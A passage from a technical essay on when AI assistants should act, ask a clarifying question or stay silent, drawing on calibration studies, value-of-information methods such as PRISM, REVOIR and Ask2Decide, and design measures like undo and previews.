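All three were far too confident, and their estimates barely separated the fixes that worked from those that didn't. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

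Other tasks give similar results. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested five models on simulated shopping, housework and websites. All five were overconfident, and GPT-5.1's calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 in every condition, and depended more on the model than on the catalogue it was recommending from. When stated confidence varies this little, a designer can't use it to decide when an assistant should act, whatever the threshold.

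These studies measure whether the agent did a task correctly, which is only part of whether the user wants the action. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested. A designer therefore has to measure the gap for the specific model and kind of action.

### Agreement among samples

Another method is to run the model several times on the same input and use the share of runs that agree as the estimate. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions that required searching for several facts. On 100 of them, agreement detected failures better than stated confidence did for all three models compared, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 against 0.48 to 0.55.

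Three of the four models were 87–88% accurate when they answered only if three runs agreed, which happened on 54–62% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro was only 73% accurate under the same rule. If a wrong action loses ten times what a right one gains, even 88% accuracy is too low to justify acting, because the expected utility is 0.88 − 0.12 × 10 = −0.32. Checking for agreement also misses errors that a model repeats across runs, which made up 61% of Claude's errors.

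*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a hard science question, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and these were exam questions, but the cause of the errors could affect any assistant. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that high agreement on a wrong answer requires one wrong answer to attract most of the samples. If the model systematically misreads a request, even unanimous agreement can't guarantee that its answer is right, because every sample may share the misreading.

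Sampling also multiplies the compute needed. An agent has to compare plans before carrying one out, because it can't repeat an action such as sending an email to see whether the results match.

### What the assistant is unsure about

A single probability can combine several kinds of doubt, and asking the user resolves only some of them. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that the user wants a report sent to a client, and attaches the right file 80% of the time. The chance that it sends a wanted email with the right file is 0.56. If it asks whether to send the report and the user says yes, that chance rises only to 0.80. With *L* at 10, and a wrong attachment as harmful as an unwanted email, sending still has an expected utility of −1.2, so the assistant needs to check the file first.

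| What the assistant doesn't know | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| What the request means | Two clients are called Anna | Asking which one |
| What this user usually prefers | The estimate comes from other users' habits | Asking about the usual preference |
| What the user wants today | The user accepts about half of all lunch invitations | Asking about this lunch |
| Which option to take when the user likes them equally | Two meeting rooms are free | Picking one |
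| Whether it can do the task | It often attaches the wrong file | Checking before it acts |

An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that the same probability can call for different behavior depending on the source of the uncertainty. If an estimate of 0.6 comes from other people's habits, the assistant can learn something lasting by asking. If it comes from long observation of a user whose choices vary, more questions may never produce a stable prediction, and a reversible action may be better. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. However, a user with no fixed habit may still know what they want today.

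Matsnev tested a simple way to separate doubt about the request from doubt about the agent's own ability. At each step, the agent scored how incomplete the request was and, separately, how confident it was in the action. It asked for clarification only if the incompleteness score was at least 0.5, so doubt about its ability didn't trigger a question. Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks to see whether agents would ask for them.

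The measure was *F1*, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). In the household simulation, the average F1 across the five models was 0.68 for agents that gave separate numbers and 0.39 for agents that gave a single confidence. But in the shopping simulation, GPT-5.1 asked about only 11% of the incomplete requests, and only 27% of its questions were about incomplete requests, which is worse than asking at random. The extra instructions also seem to have distracted the agents slightly, since average task success over all the benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%.

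Methods that give a single score handle ambiguity poorly. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on questions with one right answer, questions with several, and questions too vague to answer. Every method did worse once the last two kinds were included. When a request is ambiguous, a model's sampled answers tend to settle on one reading, so the model looks sure. When several answers are right, its sampled answers differ and it looks unsure, although any of them would be acceptable.

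In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) had models list possible readings of a question and measured how spread out the readings were, without answering any of them. For "When did the series The Office end?", the readings include the American and British versions. This method used far less computation than comparing answers and detected ambiguity slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.63 rather than 0.61. An assistant that relies on such a signal will still miss many requests it should ask about.

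### Checking a high threshold

Users can lose a lot if a designer wrongly trusts a probability of 0.98, and it takes many cases to check one. Suppose the assistant makes no errors in *n* independent cases. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below 2%, the designer needs *n* large enough that a 2% error rate would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 149

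Showing with 95% confidence that an assistant's error rate is below 2% takes 149 cases without an error, or 236 cases with one error. A limit of 1% takes 299 cases without an error, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even an assistant with a true error rate of 1% has a 22% chance of getting through 149 cases without an error.

Only cases in which the assistant would act count towards the total. If its estimate exceeds the threshold for one email in twenty, the designer needs about 3,000 emails to collect 150 cases. The designer also needs a separate set of cases for any kind of action on which the assistant may be less reliable.

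It is also hard to show that an extra check improves an assistant that is already accurate. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, points out that a check that only replaces wrong answers can't change more outcomes than there were errors. In one of Sethi's tests, the check could reach only four errors, but a statistically significant result required six changed outcomes, so even a perfect check would have failed the test. An assistant that is right 98% of the time makes about four errors in 200 cases, so its designer would face the same problem with a test of that size.

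### PRISM's two probabilities

*PRISM* combines most of these elements and estimates what users want rather than whether an answer is correct. Its agent watches someone coding, writing or going about daily life and decides whether to offer help. It estimates the probability that the user needs help, p_need, and the probability that the user would accept the offer, p_accept.

An offer the user doesn't accept costs C_FA. Silence costs C_FN if the user needed help and would have accepted it. The expected cost of an offer is (1 − p_accept) × C_FA, and the expected cost of silence is p_accept × p_need × C_FN. The agent should make the offer if it costs no more than silence:

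(1 − p_accept) × C_FA ≤ p_accept × p_need × C_FN

C_FA ≤ p_accept × (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

This is the action threshold *L*/(*B* + *L*), with C_FA as the loss and p_need × C_FN as the benefit. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the acceptance probability must reach 0.33 when the user certainly needs help, 0.50 when p_need is 0.5 and 0.83 when it is 0.1.

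Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that need and acceptance are independent once the agent has taken the situation into account. But people probably accept help more often when they need it. If both probabilities are 0.6 and the user would accept help exactly when they need it, the chance of both is 0.6, not 0.36, so multiplying makes the agent too reluctant to act.

(An appendix to *PRISM* prints a different formula, in which the threshold rises with need, and describes it as the one in the code. The results fit the derived rule better. As false alarms went from a quarter of the cost of a miss to 1.2 times that cost, recall fell from 100% to 90% and precision rose from 70% to 77%, as they should when the threshold rises.)

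The agent first makes a fast estimate of p_accept. If the estimate is within 0.1 of the threshold, the agent reasons at greater length and estimates again, because a small correction there can change the decision. About 11% of cases got this second estimate. F1 was 88.2% with it, 83.1% with only fast estimates and 86.8% when the agent reasoned at length about every case. The second estimate added 20 milliseconds to 95th-percentile latency, while reasoning at length about every case added 136. Margins of 0.05 and 0.15 gave an F1 of only about 85%, so part of the advantage of 0.1 may be luck.

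The agent used Qwen3-8B, trained on 1,800 examples from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The training data favored examples with accepted offers and accurate probabilities. The main test used 233 clips of user activity. Three language models voted on whether the user needed help and would accept it, and their judgments matched those of human volunteers on 89% of a sample.

| System | Recall | False alarms | F1 |
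|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2-7B-Proactive | 100.0% | 50.2% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 73.8% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| *PRISM* | 98.9% | 22.9% | 86.6% |

The false-alarm rate here is the share of offers that users didn't want. *PRISM* has a rate of 22.9%, less than half that of earlier systems such as Qwen2-7B-Proactive. Most of that improvement comes from the newer underlying model, Qwen3-8B, which had a rate of 26.7% before any training. *PRISM* improves on that model more in recall than in false alarms. Human judges also preferred *PRISM* to DeepSeek-R1, counting 25.9% of *PRISM*'s offers as false alarms and 29.7% of DeepSeek-R1's.

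### When a plain cut-off did better

*PRISM* also compared three thresholds on the untrained model, without recalibrating its probabilities: a fixed cut-off of 0.5, a static threshold set from the two costs alone, and a dynamic threshold that also used p_need.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 92.4% | 72.0% | 80.7% |
| Static, from costs | 38.5% | 59.7% | 46.8% |
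| Dynamic, from costs and need | 72.4% | 68.3% | 70.3% |

The fixed cut-off, which ignored the costs, scored much higher on F1. Because F1 ignores the costs too, a threshold can score badly on it and still avoid the errors users mind most, but that is unlikely to be what happened here. For every 100 cases in which users wanted help, the figures imply about 8 misses and 36 false alarms with the fixed cut-off, and 61 misses and 26 false alarms with the static threshold. The static threshold therefore avoided 10 false alarms but added about 54 misses, which is better only if a false alarm costs more than five times as much as a miss. The reported accuracies don't quite fit these counts, and adjusting for them lowers that ratio to a little over two. *PRISM* doesn't give the costs behind this comparison, but in its other tests a false alarm never cost more than 1.2 times as much as a miss.

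*PRISM* attributes the result to poor calibration, which is plausible but may not be the whole problem. A stricter cut-off should raise precision, but here precision fell by 12 points. The static threshold's low recall suggests that it was a higher cut-off on the same scores. If so, users wanted about 84% of the offers it held back and only 60% of those it let through. The model would then have given higher scores to the offers users wanted less often, and no recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can fix that.

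The formula assumes correct probabilities, so the result doesn't refute it, but it does show that putting costs into a threshold can make an assistant worse if its probabilities are bad. *PRISM* states that dynamic thresholds beat fixed ones after training and calibration, but doesn't report that comparison. It does show that the trained model benefits from estimating need. When the researchers set p_need to 1 for every case, which turns the dynamic threshold into the static one, precision fell from 77% to 46%. We still don't know whether the full rule would also beat a cut-off of 0.5 on the trained model.

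### Allowing for a poor estimate

Recalibration is the easiest remedy. The designer collects cases with known outcomes and replaces each stated probability with the success rate observed at that level, so that 0.95 becomes 0.80 if the assistant was right in 80% of those cases. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve for this purpose and cut GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but the corrected estimates were no better at separating successes from failures. Most of them probably lie near the overall success rate of 35%, so an assistant that used them with *L* at 10 would almost never act, which is safer than acting on 73% but not very helpful.

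In *PRISM*, recalibration lowered the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.12 for need and from 0.13 to 0.07 for acceptance. The remaining errors are tolerable for an offer of help but far too large for an action with a threshold of 0.98.

Training can also improve the ranking. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a Llama 3 model to state its confidence, which reduced its calibration error on two sets of questions from 0.41 to 0.16 and from 0.46 to 0.09. The model still answered most questions incorrectly, but the share of its wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.5 fell from 85% to 13% on one set and from 92% to 4% on the other.

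When there are few cases to calibrate on, the designer can add a safety margin. Suppose users wanted the action in 48 of the 50 past cases that got a high estimate. The observed rate is 96%, but the lower limit at 95% confidence is 88%. With *L* at 10 and no chance to ask, the assistant should act at 96% but not at 88%. Using the lower figure gives up some benefit if the true rate is 96%, but it is still sensible for harmful actions because cases above a high threshold include more than their share of overestimates.

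If the assistant can ask, the designer can apply the margin by widening the range of probabilities in which it asks. With *L* at 10 and the usual question costs, the threshold between asking and acting is 0.98. If the assistant's estimates may be 0.05 too high, the threshold rises to 1.03. No probability can exceed 1, so the assistant should always ask before taking an action this harmful.

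## Working out whether a question is worth asking

The two-threshold rule covers a single yes-or-no question, whether the user wants this action. An assistant can usually ask about many other things, such as the recipient, the deadline or the version of a file. It then has to decide which question to ask, if any, and that depends on what it would do with the answer.

### The value of an answer

The *value of information* of a question is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now. The assistant can't know which answer it will get, so it finds the best action for each possible answer and averages the expected values of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is. The *net value* is the value of information minus the cost of asking. The assistant should ask the question with the highest net value, as long as that is above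 zero.

For a single yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as the thresholds. If the user answers truthfully, the assistant acts on a yes and stays silent on a no, which is worth *pB* on average. Without the answer, its best option is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* or zero, whichever is larger. The value of information is therefore the smaller of *pB* and (1 − *p*)*L*. In the running example, at *p* = 0.5, this value is 0.5 and asking itself lowers utility by 0.15 on average, so the net value is 0.35, as before.

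The question that tells the assistant the most about the user may not be the most valuable one to ask. Suppose a user writes "Send Anna the budget" without saying what it is for.

| Purpose | Probability | Version the user wants sent |
|---|---|---|
| Board meeting | 0.45 | Summary |
| Staff meeting | 0.35 | Summary |
| Audit | 0.20 | Full spreadsheet |

Sending the right version is worth 1, sending the wrong one −1 and sending nothing 0. Asking a question subtracts 0.1. Sending the summary now has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

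The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. It is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The *information gain* of a question is how much its answer lowers the entropy on average. Here the entropy is 1.51 bits before the question is asked.

| Question | Information gain | Value of best action after the answer | Value of information | Net value |
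|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it for the board?" | 0.99 bits | 0.60 | 0 | −0.10 |
| "Is it for the audit?" | 0.72 bits | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The question about the board removes more uncertainty because its two answers are almost equally likely. But the assistant should send the summary if the answer is yes, and also if it is no, because a staff meeting is still more likely than an audit. The question is worth nothing because the answer can't change what the assistant does. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help the agent choose a flight.

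Higher stakes can make the same question valuable. If sending the wrong version costs 3 instead of 1, sending the summary now is worth only 0.2. After hearing that the budget is not for the board, the assistant would do better to send nothing. The question about the board is now worth 0.25, although it removes exactly as much uncertainty as before. (The question about the audit is still better, at 0.80.)

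If an assistant's probabilities are correct, the value of information is never negative, because the assistant can always ignore an answer. But a real agent can do worse after asking because, as Huang and colleagues point out, it may misuse the answer. They therefore measure a question's value by how much better that agent does after asking than it does without asking.

People also seem to ask more when they have more to lose by guessing. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people choose replies for someone such as a bartender asked what drinks there are. When the customer's taste was unclear, participants asked about it more often, but only if the full list was long. In a second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they were to ask before following an instruction. The rating rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there were two possible cupboards to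 open instead of one, and a third cupboard added nothing. Making the possible mistake more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only four or five points. People's habits are therefore a poor guide to how much more an assistant should ask when the stakes rise.

### Estimating the value with a language model

The budget example specified the intentions, their probabilities and the possible answers. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model supply these while it works with the user. At each turn, the agent does the following.

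1. It lists the possible intentions and gives each a probability.
2. It calculates the expected utility of each action and notes the best.
3. It writes a few candidate questions, with a fixed set of answers such as yes and no.
4. For each question, it predicts how a user with each intention would answer. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities of the intentions gives the probability of each answer.
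5. For each possible answer, it adds the imagined exchange to the conversation, estimates the probabilities of the intentions again and finds the best action.
6. It averages the values of those actions, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question.
7. If the highest net value is above zero, it asks that question, adds the user's real answer to the conversation and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

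The agent also stops when it reaches a question limit. The method needs no training or tuned threshold, but it needs a utility for each outcome and a penalty for each question.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a game of Twenty Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct answer earned 1 point. In a medical version, it had to choose among 15 diseases, and a correct answer earned 10 points. In the third task, it had to predict which of three flights a user would prefer after seeing five of the user's earlier choices. In the fourth, it shopped from instructions with details removed, so "a red Adidas T-shirt in medium" might become "a T-shirt".

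Two games, each with a penalty of 0.05 per question, show how the method responds to stakes. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, although it was only 55% confident. An agent that kept asking until it was 90% confident would have asked nine more questions and made the same guess. In the medical game, the 90% agent would have stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent asked thirteen questions and correctly diagnosed constipation. Dong and colleagues chose these games as illustrations, so the games don't show how often such results occur.

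### How large the gains were

Dong and colleagues mainly compared their method with agents that never asked questions, asked a fixed number, decided for themselves when to stop, or stopped at a set level of confidence. They tuned the number of questions and the confidence level for each setting. They report that their method matched or beat the best of these agents in 18 of 20 conditions, with gains of up to 1.36 points "in high-cost settings".

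The 1.36 comes from the animal and medical games combined, played by Gemini.

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The largest gain came at the middle cost, and the method lost at the two highest. At 0.20, the best policy was to ask nothing. The method asks only when the expected gain is positive, so a loss suggests that it overestimated the value of the answers.

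The size of the gain is also hard to interpret. The detailed results suggest that the scores are totals over ten animal games and one diagnosis, with a maximum of 20 points, which would make the gain of 1.36 about 7% of the maximum. An appendix gives different results for the same games, model and cost, with 4.05 for value of information and 3.79 for the best alternative, a difference of only 0.26. For flights and shopping, where scores are mostly between 0 and 1, value of information differs from the best alternative by a few hundredths at most.

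Dong and colleagues also highlight a score of 14.14 for GPT-4.1 in the combined games, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence cut-off. That gap is larger than 1.36, but an agent that simply asked up to 20 questions scored higher than both, at 14.40. Counting this case, the method scored below the best alternative in at least five conditions, three of them by small amounts. The figure of 18 out of 20 therefore seems to include small shortfalls as matches.

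The results still support using value of information to avoid tuning. The best alternative changed with the task and the cost, and a designer who picked the wrong one could lose far more than these differences. In the combined games at a cost of 0.05, for example, GPT-4.1 scored 2.97 with a confidence cut-off of 0.5, 7.84 with a cut-off of 0.9 and 9.07 with value of information.

### Acting first and being corrected

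An assistant that guesses wrong can sometimes try again after the user corrects it, for example by saying which film they meant. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and includes the chance of such a correction in the value of acting.

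A simplified case shows why this matters. Suppose the user certainly wants an answer, the assistant's guess is right with probability *p*, and either a question or a correction would tell it everything it needs. A question costs *q* every time, but a correction costs *k* only when the guess is wrong. Ignoring any other harm from a wrong answer, asking is better only if

*q* < (1 − *p*)*k*.

If *p* is 0.7, *q* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.2, asking reduces utility by 0.1 and acting first reduces it by 0.06 on average. The assistant should act, even though it will be wrong three times in ten and each correction reduces utility by twice as much as a question.

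REVOIR estimates both values much as Dong and colleagues do. In its question-answering version, a language model writes five hypotheses about what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then writes five candidate questions and simulates an answer to each under every hypothesis. When the user can correct the agent, it also simulates a correction for each hypothesis. REVOIR sets the probability of needing a correction to one minus the probability of the most likely hypothesis. It penalizes a message according to how far it exceeds a word limit that the user sets.

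Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. In one version the agent's first answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it. The table shows the average number of messages per conversation for Llama 3.1 8B, with the most generous word limits for the first two methods.

| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Questions, if the user can correct it | Corrections | Questions and corrections together |
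|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 |
| Information gain minus costs | 9.06 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 10.21 |
| Entropy cut-off | 3.86 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 11.86 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 5.09 |

ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. The entropy cut-off keeps asking until uncertainty falls below a fixed level. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions and its answers were slightly better, at 0.562 out of 1 compared with 0.553. It often inferred that asking would be no better than answering now and being corrected later. With the tightest word limits, however, corrections outnumbered the questions they replaced, and the total of questions and corrections rose from 1.94 to 2.24.

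The second test was ADAPT, a simulation in which an agent prepares meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of preferences for new kinds of users and 58.8% for kinds it had seen. A policy fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR had no training, but its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples it satisfied 49.5% and 51.5%, about the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

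Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for asking a question in ADAPT at just 0.0005, so REVOIR must have skipped most questions because it estimated that the answers would change very little. REVOIR needed the examples in its prompt to beat an agent that always asked, so its lead of about six points probably comes from the extra information in them. Keeping a separate estimate for each preference helped substantially.

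### More reasoning, fewer questions

Giving a model more time to think does not necessarily help it work out when to ask. In the CondAmbigQA tests, GPT-5.4-mini under ReAct asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above low, and its answers improved only a little and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models. They suggest that the models spent the extra effort on composing an answer rather than on considering whether they had understood the question.

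Answering directly is sometimes better than asking. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by answering directly than with any method that asked questions. Its answers tended to cover several interpretations of the question. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions, while GPT-5.4-mini named only the one from the 1947 film. The scoring favored this strategy because it didn't penalize length. The strategy can still be a good one when the extra text takes less effort to read than a question takes to answer, but an agent can't cover several interpretations when it has to send one email or delete one folder.

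### When a simpler rule is good enough

A confidence cut-off takes far less computation than either method. On CondAmbigQA, REVOIR used four to eight times as many tokens as plain ReAct because it had to simulate so many answers. If an assistant handles one kind of action, has one question to ask and faces stable costs, well-chosen thresholds lead to the same decisions as calculating the value of information. The longer calculation helps when stakes vary or there are several questions to choose from.

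Even then, calculating a question's value helps little if the model can't predict users' answers or how those answers would affect its work. Huang and colleagues adapted Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method as one of three baselines that ask the user a question when a score passes a tuned threshold. The other two scored how ambiguous the request was and how unsure the model was about the user's intent. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, the value-of-information method did best of the three in three of ten settings, the ambiguity score in four and the uncertainty score in three.

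The advantage of information gain is that it needs no utilities, and it works well when finding the right intention is the whole task. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) uses it to turn ambiguous requests into database queries, asking first about the choice that most reduces uncertainty over the possible queries. This makes sense because each query is a different final product, whereas the board and staff meetings called for the same summary. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives to the true intention and costs are zero.

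The strongest results for information gain come from Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent doing simulated customer service for shops and airlines, and rewarded it when the answer made the user's true goal more probable. Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. With a larger, untrained model, which asked 2.6 questions per task, success was 23.0%. Success rose more for airlines, by 5.4 points, although the training had covered only shops. But the training requires knowing each user's true goal. In a separate test, raising the limit on questions eventually stopped helping and then lowered success.

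One compromise is to measure uncertainty about what the assistant will produce instead of what the user intends. *CLAIM* (2026) chooses the question that most reduces the spread of the model's final answers. In the budget example, the uncertainty is about which version to send. Asking about the board then gains only 0.20 bits and asking about the audit gains 0.72, so the assistant correctly asks about the audit. But the board question still gains 0.20 bits even though it is worthless at the original stakes, so an assistant that ranks questions correctly by information gain may still not know when to stop asking.

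Direct comparisons mostly favor value over information gain, but the differences in accuracy are small. On CondAmbigQA with Llama 3.1 8B, when the first answer was final, REVOIR's best score was 0.553, against 0.540 for the version based on information gain. When users could correct answers, information gain scored slightly higher, at 0.577 against 0.569, but it took 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR. Huang and colleagues compared value and information gain as guides to which questions an agent should practise during training. Value gave better results in all six settings, while information gain gave worse results than no guide in two of them.

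### Finding the facts that matter

Without such a method, current agents are not good at choosing questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark built from 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows facts missing from the request and the records, and the agent can question the operator before it submits a plan.

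Optimization software measures how much each missing fact matters by finding the safest plan for an agent that doesn't know whether the fact holds, then calculating how much that plan can still lose. This is a worst-case version of the value of information, so it needs no probabilities. The benchmark also includes facts that sound just as important but don't change the best plan. In a task with two vehicles, for example, the plan changes if the agent learns that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 rather than the recorded 11:40, but not if it learns that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40.

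An agent that can tell which facts matter should learn many more facts that matter than facts that don't. The table gives results for four models, using a simulated operator meant to answer like the people in the study.

| Model | Questions per task | Facts that matter, learned before the first plan | Look-alikes learned | First plans that could not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
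| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than from an inability to plan. Asking more questions was not enough to fix this. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the similar-looking facts that didn't.

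The benchmark is stricter than many conversations because operators answer only questions about specific objects. An agent that asks "any other constraints?" learns nothing, whereas a helpful colleague might mention the early return in reply. But users often don't know which of the facts they have will affect a plan, so an assistant can't always rely on them to volunteer the right one. Tang, Fan and colleagues suggest having agents use the optimization software to rank possible questions, which none of the four agents did.

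### What the calculations take for granted

The methods of Dong and colleagues and of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues look only one question ahead. Suppose the assistant in the budget example can ask two questions, whether the email is for the board and whether it is for staff, but can't ask about the audit. Neither question has any value alone, because the summary remains the best choice whatever the answer. But two noes would show that the user needs the spreadsheet. Asking about the board, and then about staff if the answer is no, has a value of 0.40 and an average cost of 0.155. An assistant that looks only one question ahead would assign no value to either question and send the summary.

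Ask2Decide contains cases where the value of one answer depends on what else the agent knows. In the task with two vehicles, the records omit a rule that no ride may last longer than 25 minutes. Adding this rule to the records alone doesn't change the best plan, but the rule matters once the agent knows the other missing facts. The early return of vehicle 1 matters by itself, but it matters little once the agent knows the rest. A designer can have the agent evaluate pairs of questions, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

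Relying on simulated users is a more serious weakness, particularly for the finding that corrections can replace questions. In 79 sessions with 19 people, Tang, Fan and colleagues found that 43% of replies to a wrong plan didn't include the fact needed to fix it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. If each correction has a 57% chance of including that fact, the user has to correct the assistant 1.75 times on average. This raises the expected cost of acting first in the earlier example from 0.06 to 0.105, just above the 0.1 for asking, so asking becomes the better choice.

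Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user's judgments with people's. The two agreed on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations, but people accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. The researchers also tested a simulated user who dismissed a fifth of the agent's questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the best answers when its first answer was final. Neither check shows whether real users would find its questions worth answering.

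The experimenters also chose the utilities. Dong and colleagues decided that a correct diagnosis was worth ten animals and that every question reduced utility by the same amount, however many the agent had already asked. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that there is no obvious common unit for measuring both the time a long answer wastes and the damage from breaking down the wrong door. They did not test their model on such choices.

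A designer can reduce this problem by first calculating the value of the answer and then judging whether the burden of the interruption outweighs it. In the budget example, the question about the audit is worth asking if its burden on the user is below 0.40, or 40% of the benefit of sending the right file. Few designers could say whether that burden is 0.05 or 0.15, but most could tell that it is below 0.40.

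## Making wrong guesses cheaper and choosing the moment

A designer who can't make an assistant guess better can still make its wrong guesses less harmful. Horvitz made this one of his twelve principles and applied it even to LookOut's spoken questions. The character waited longer for an answer when the user was more likely to want help, and longer still if it heard "hmmm". If no answer came, it left on its own, so a needless question took little of a busy user's time. This lowers *c*₀. Other design choices lower *L* or *c*₁, though some of them also reduce *B*.

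### Undo, previews and doing less

An undo function lowers *L*. If one click completely removes an unwanted appointment in the running example, *L* covers only the trouble of noticing the entry and clicking, and might fall from 1 to 0.3.

| Threshold | Without undo (*L* = 1) | With undo (*L* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Action threshold *p** | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Silence–ask | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Ask–act | 0.82 | 0.50 |

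At a goal probability of 0.6, the assistant should now add the appointment without asking, because adding it has an expected utility of 0.48, compared with 0.44 for asking. The silence–ask threshold stays at 0.11 because nobody can undo an interruption. If undo brought *L* down to 0.125 or less, asking would never be the best option. REVOIR similarly asked fewer questions by relying on users to correct wrong answers. Kocielnik and colleagues thought users tolerated stray highlights because they were easy to ignore.

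A preview shows the user a change before it takes effect. Compared with acting at once, it lowers *L* to the effort of reading and rejecting the change, but it also lowers *B*, because the user has to read and accept even a change they wanted. Compared with a plain question, it lowers *c*₁, since the work is finished by the time the user says yes. It may raise *c*₀, because a draft takes longer to read than "Shall I reply?" A user who can see the text and the recipient is also more likely to spot a mistake before approving the change.

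The size of the change matters too. In pilot sessions for *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), seven professional developers tried an assistant that suggested improvements to their code. They valued being able to inspect edits first, and preferred several small patches to one large edit. One developer found a large edit "too risky to accept all at once".

When LookOut couldn't find a definite day and time in a message, it opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. Horvitz preferred "doing less" correctly to making a precise guess that the user might have to undo.

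In the earlier case, the assistant is 90% sure the user wants an appointment but only 63% sure of the one it would enter, because it often gets the day wrong. Entering the appointment is worth 0.63 − 0.37 = 0.26, and asking first is worth 0.47. Showing the calendar for the right week might be worth only 0.6 to a user who wants an appointment and −0.3 to one who doesn't. But it helps whichever day is right, so its expected value is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.51, the highest of the three. Most of that advantage comes from the higher probability, since at 0.63 the week view would be worth only 0.27.

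### When undo fails

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and outsiders must not have seen the change or acted on it. An email to a client fails the last condition once the client reads it, even if the sender can delete the message.

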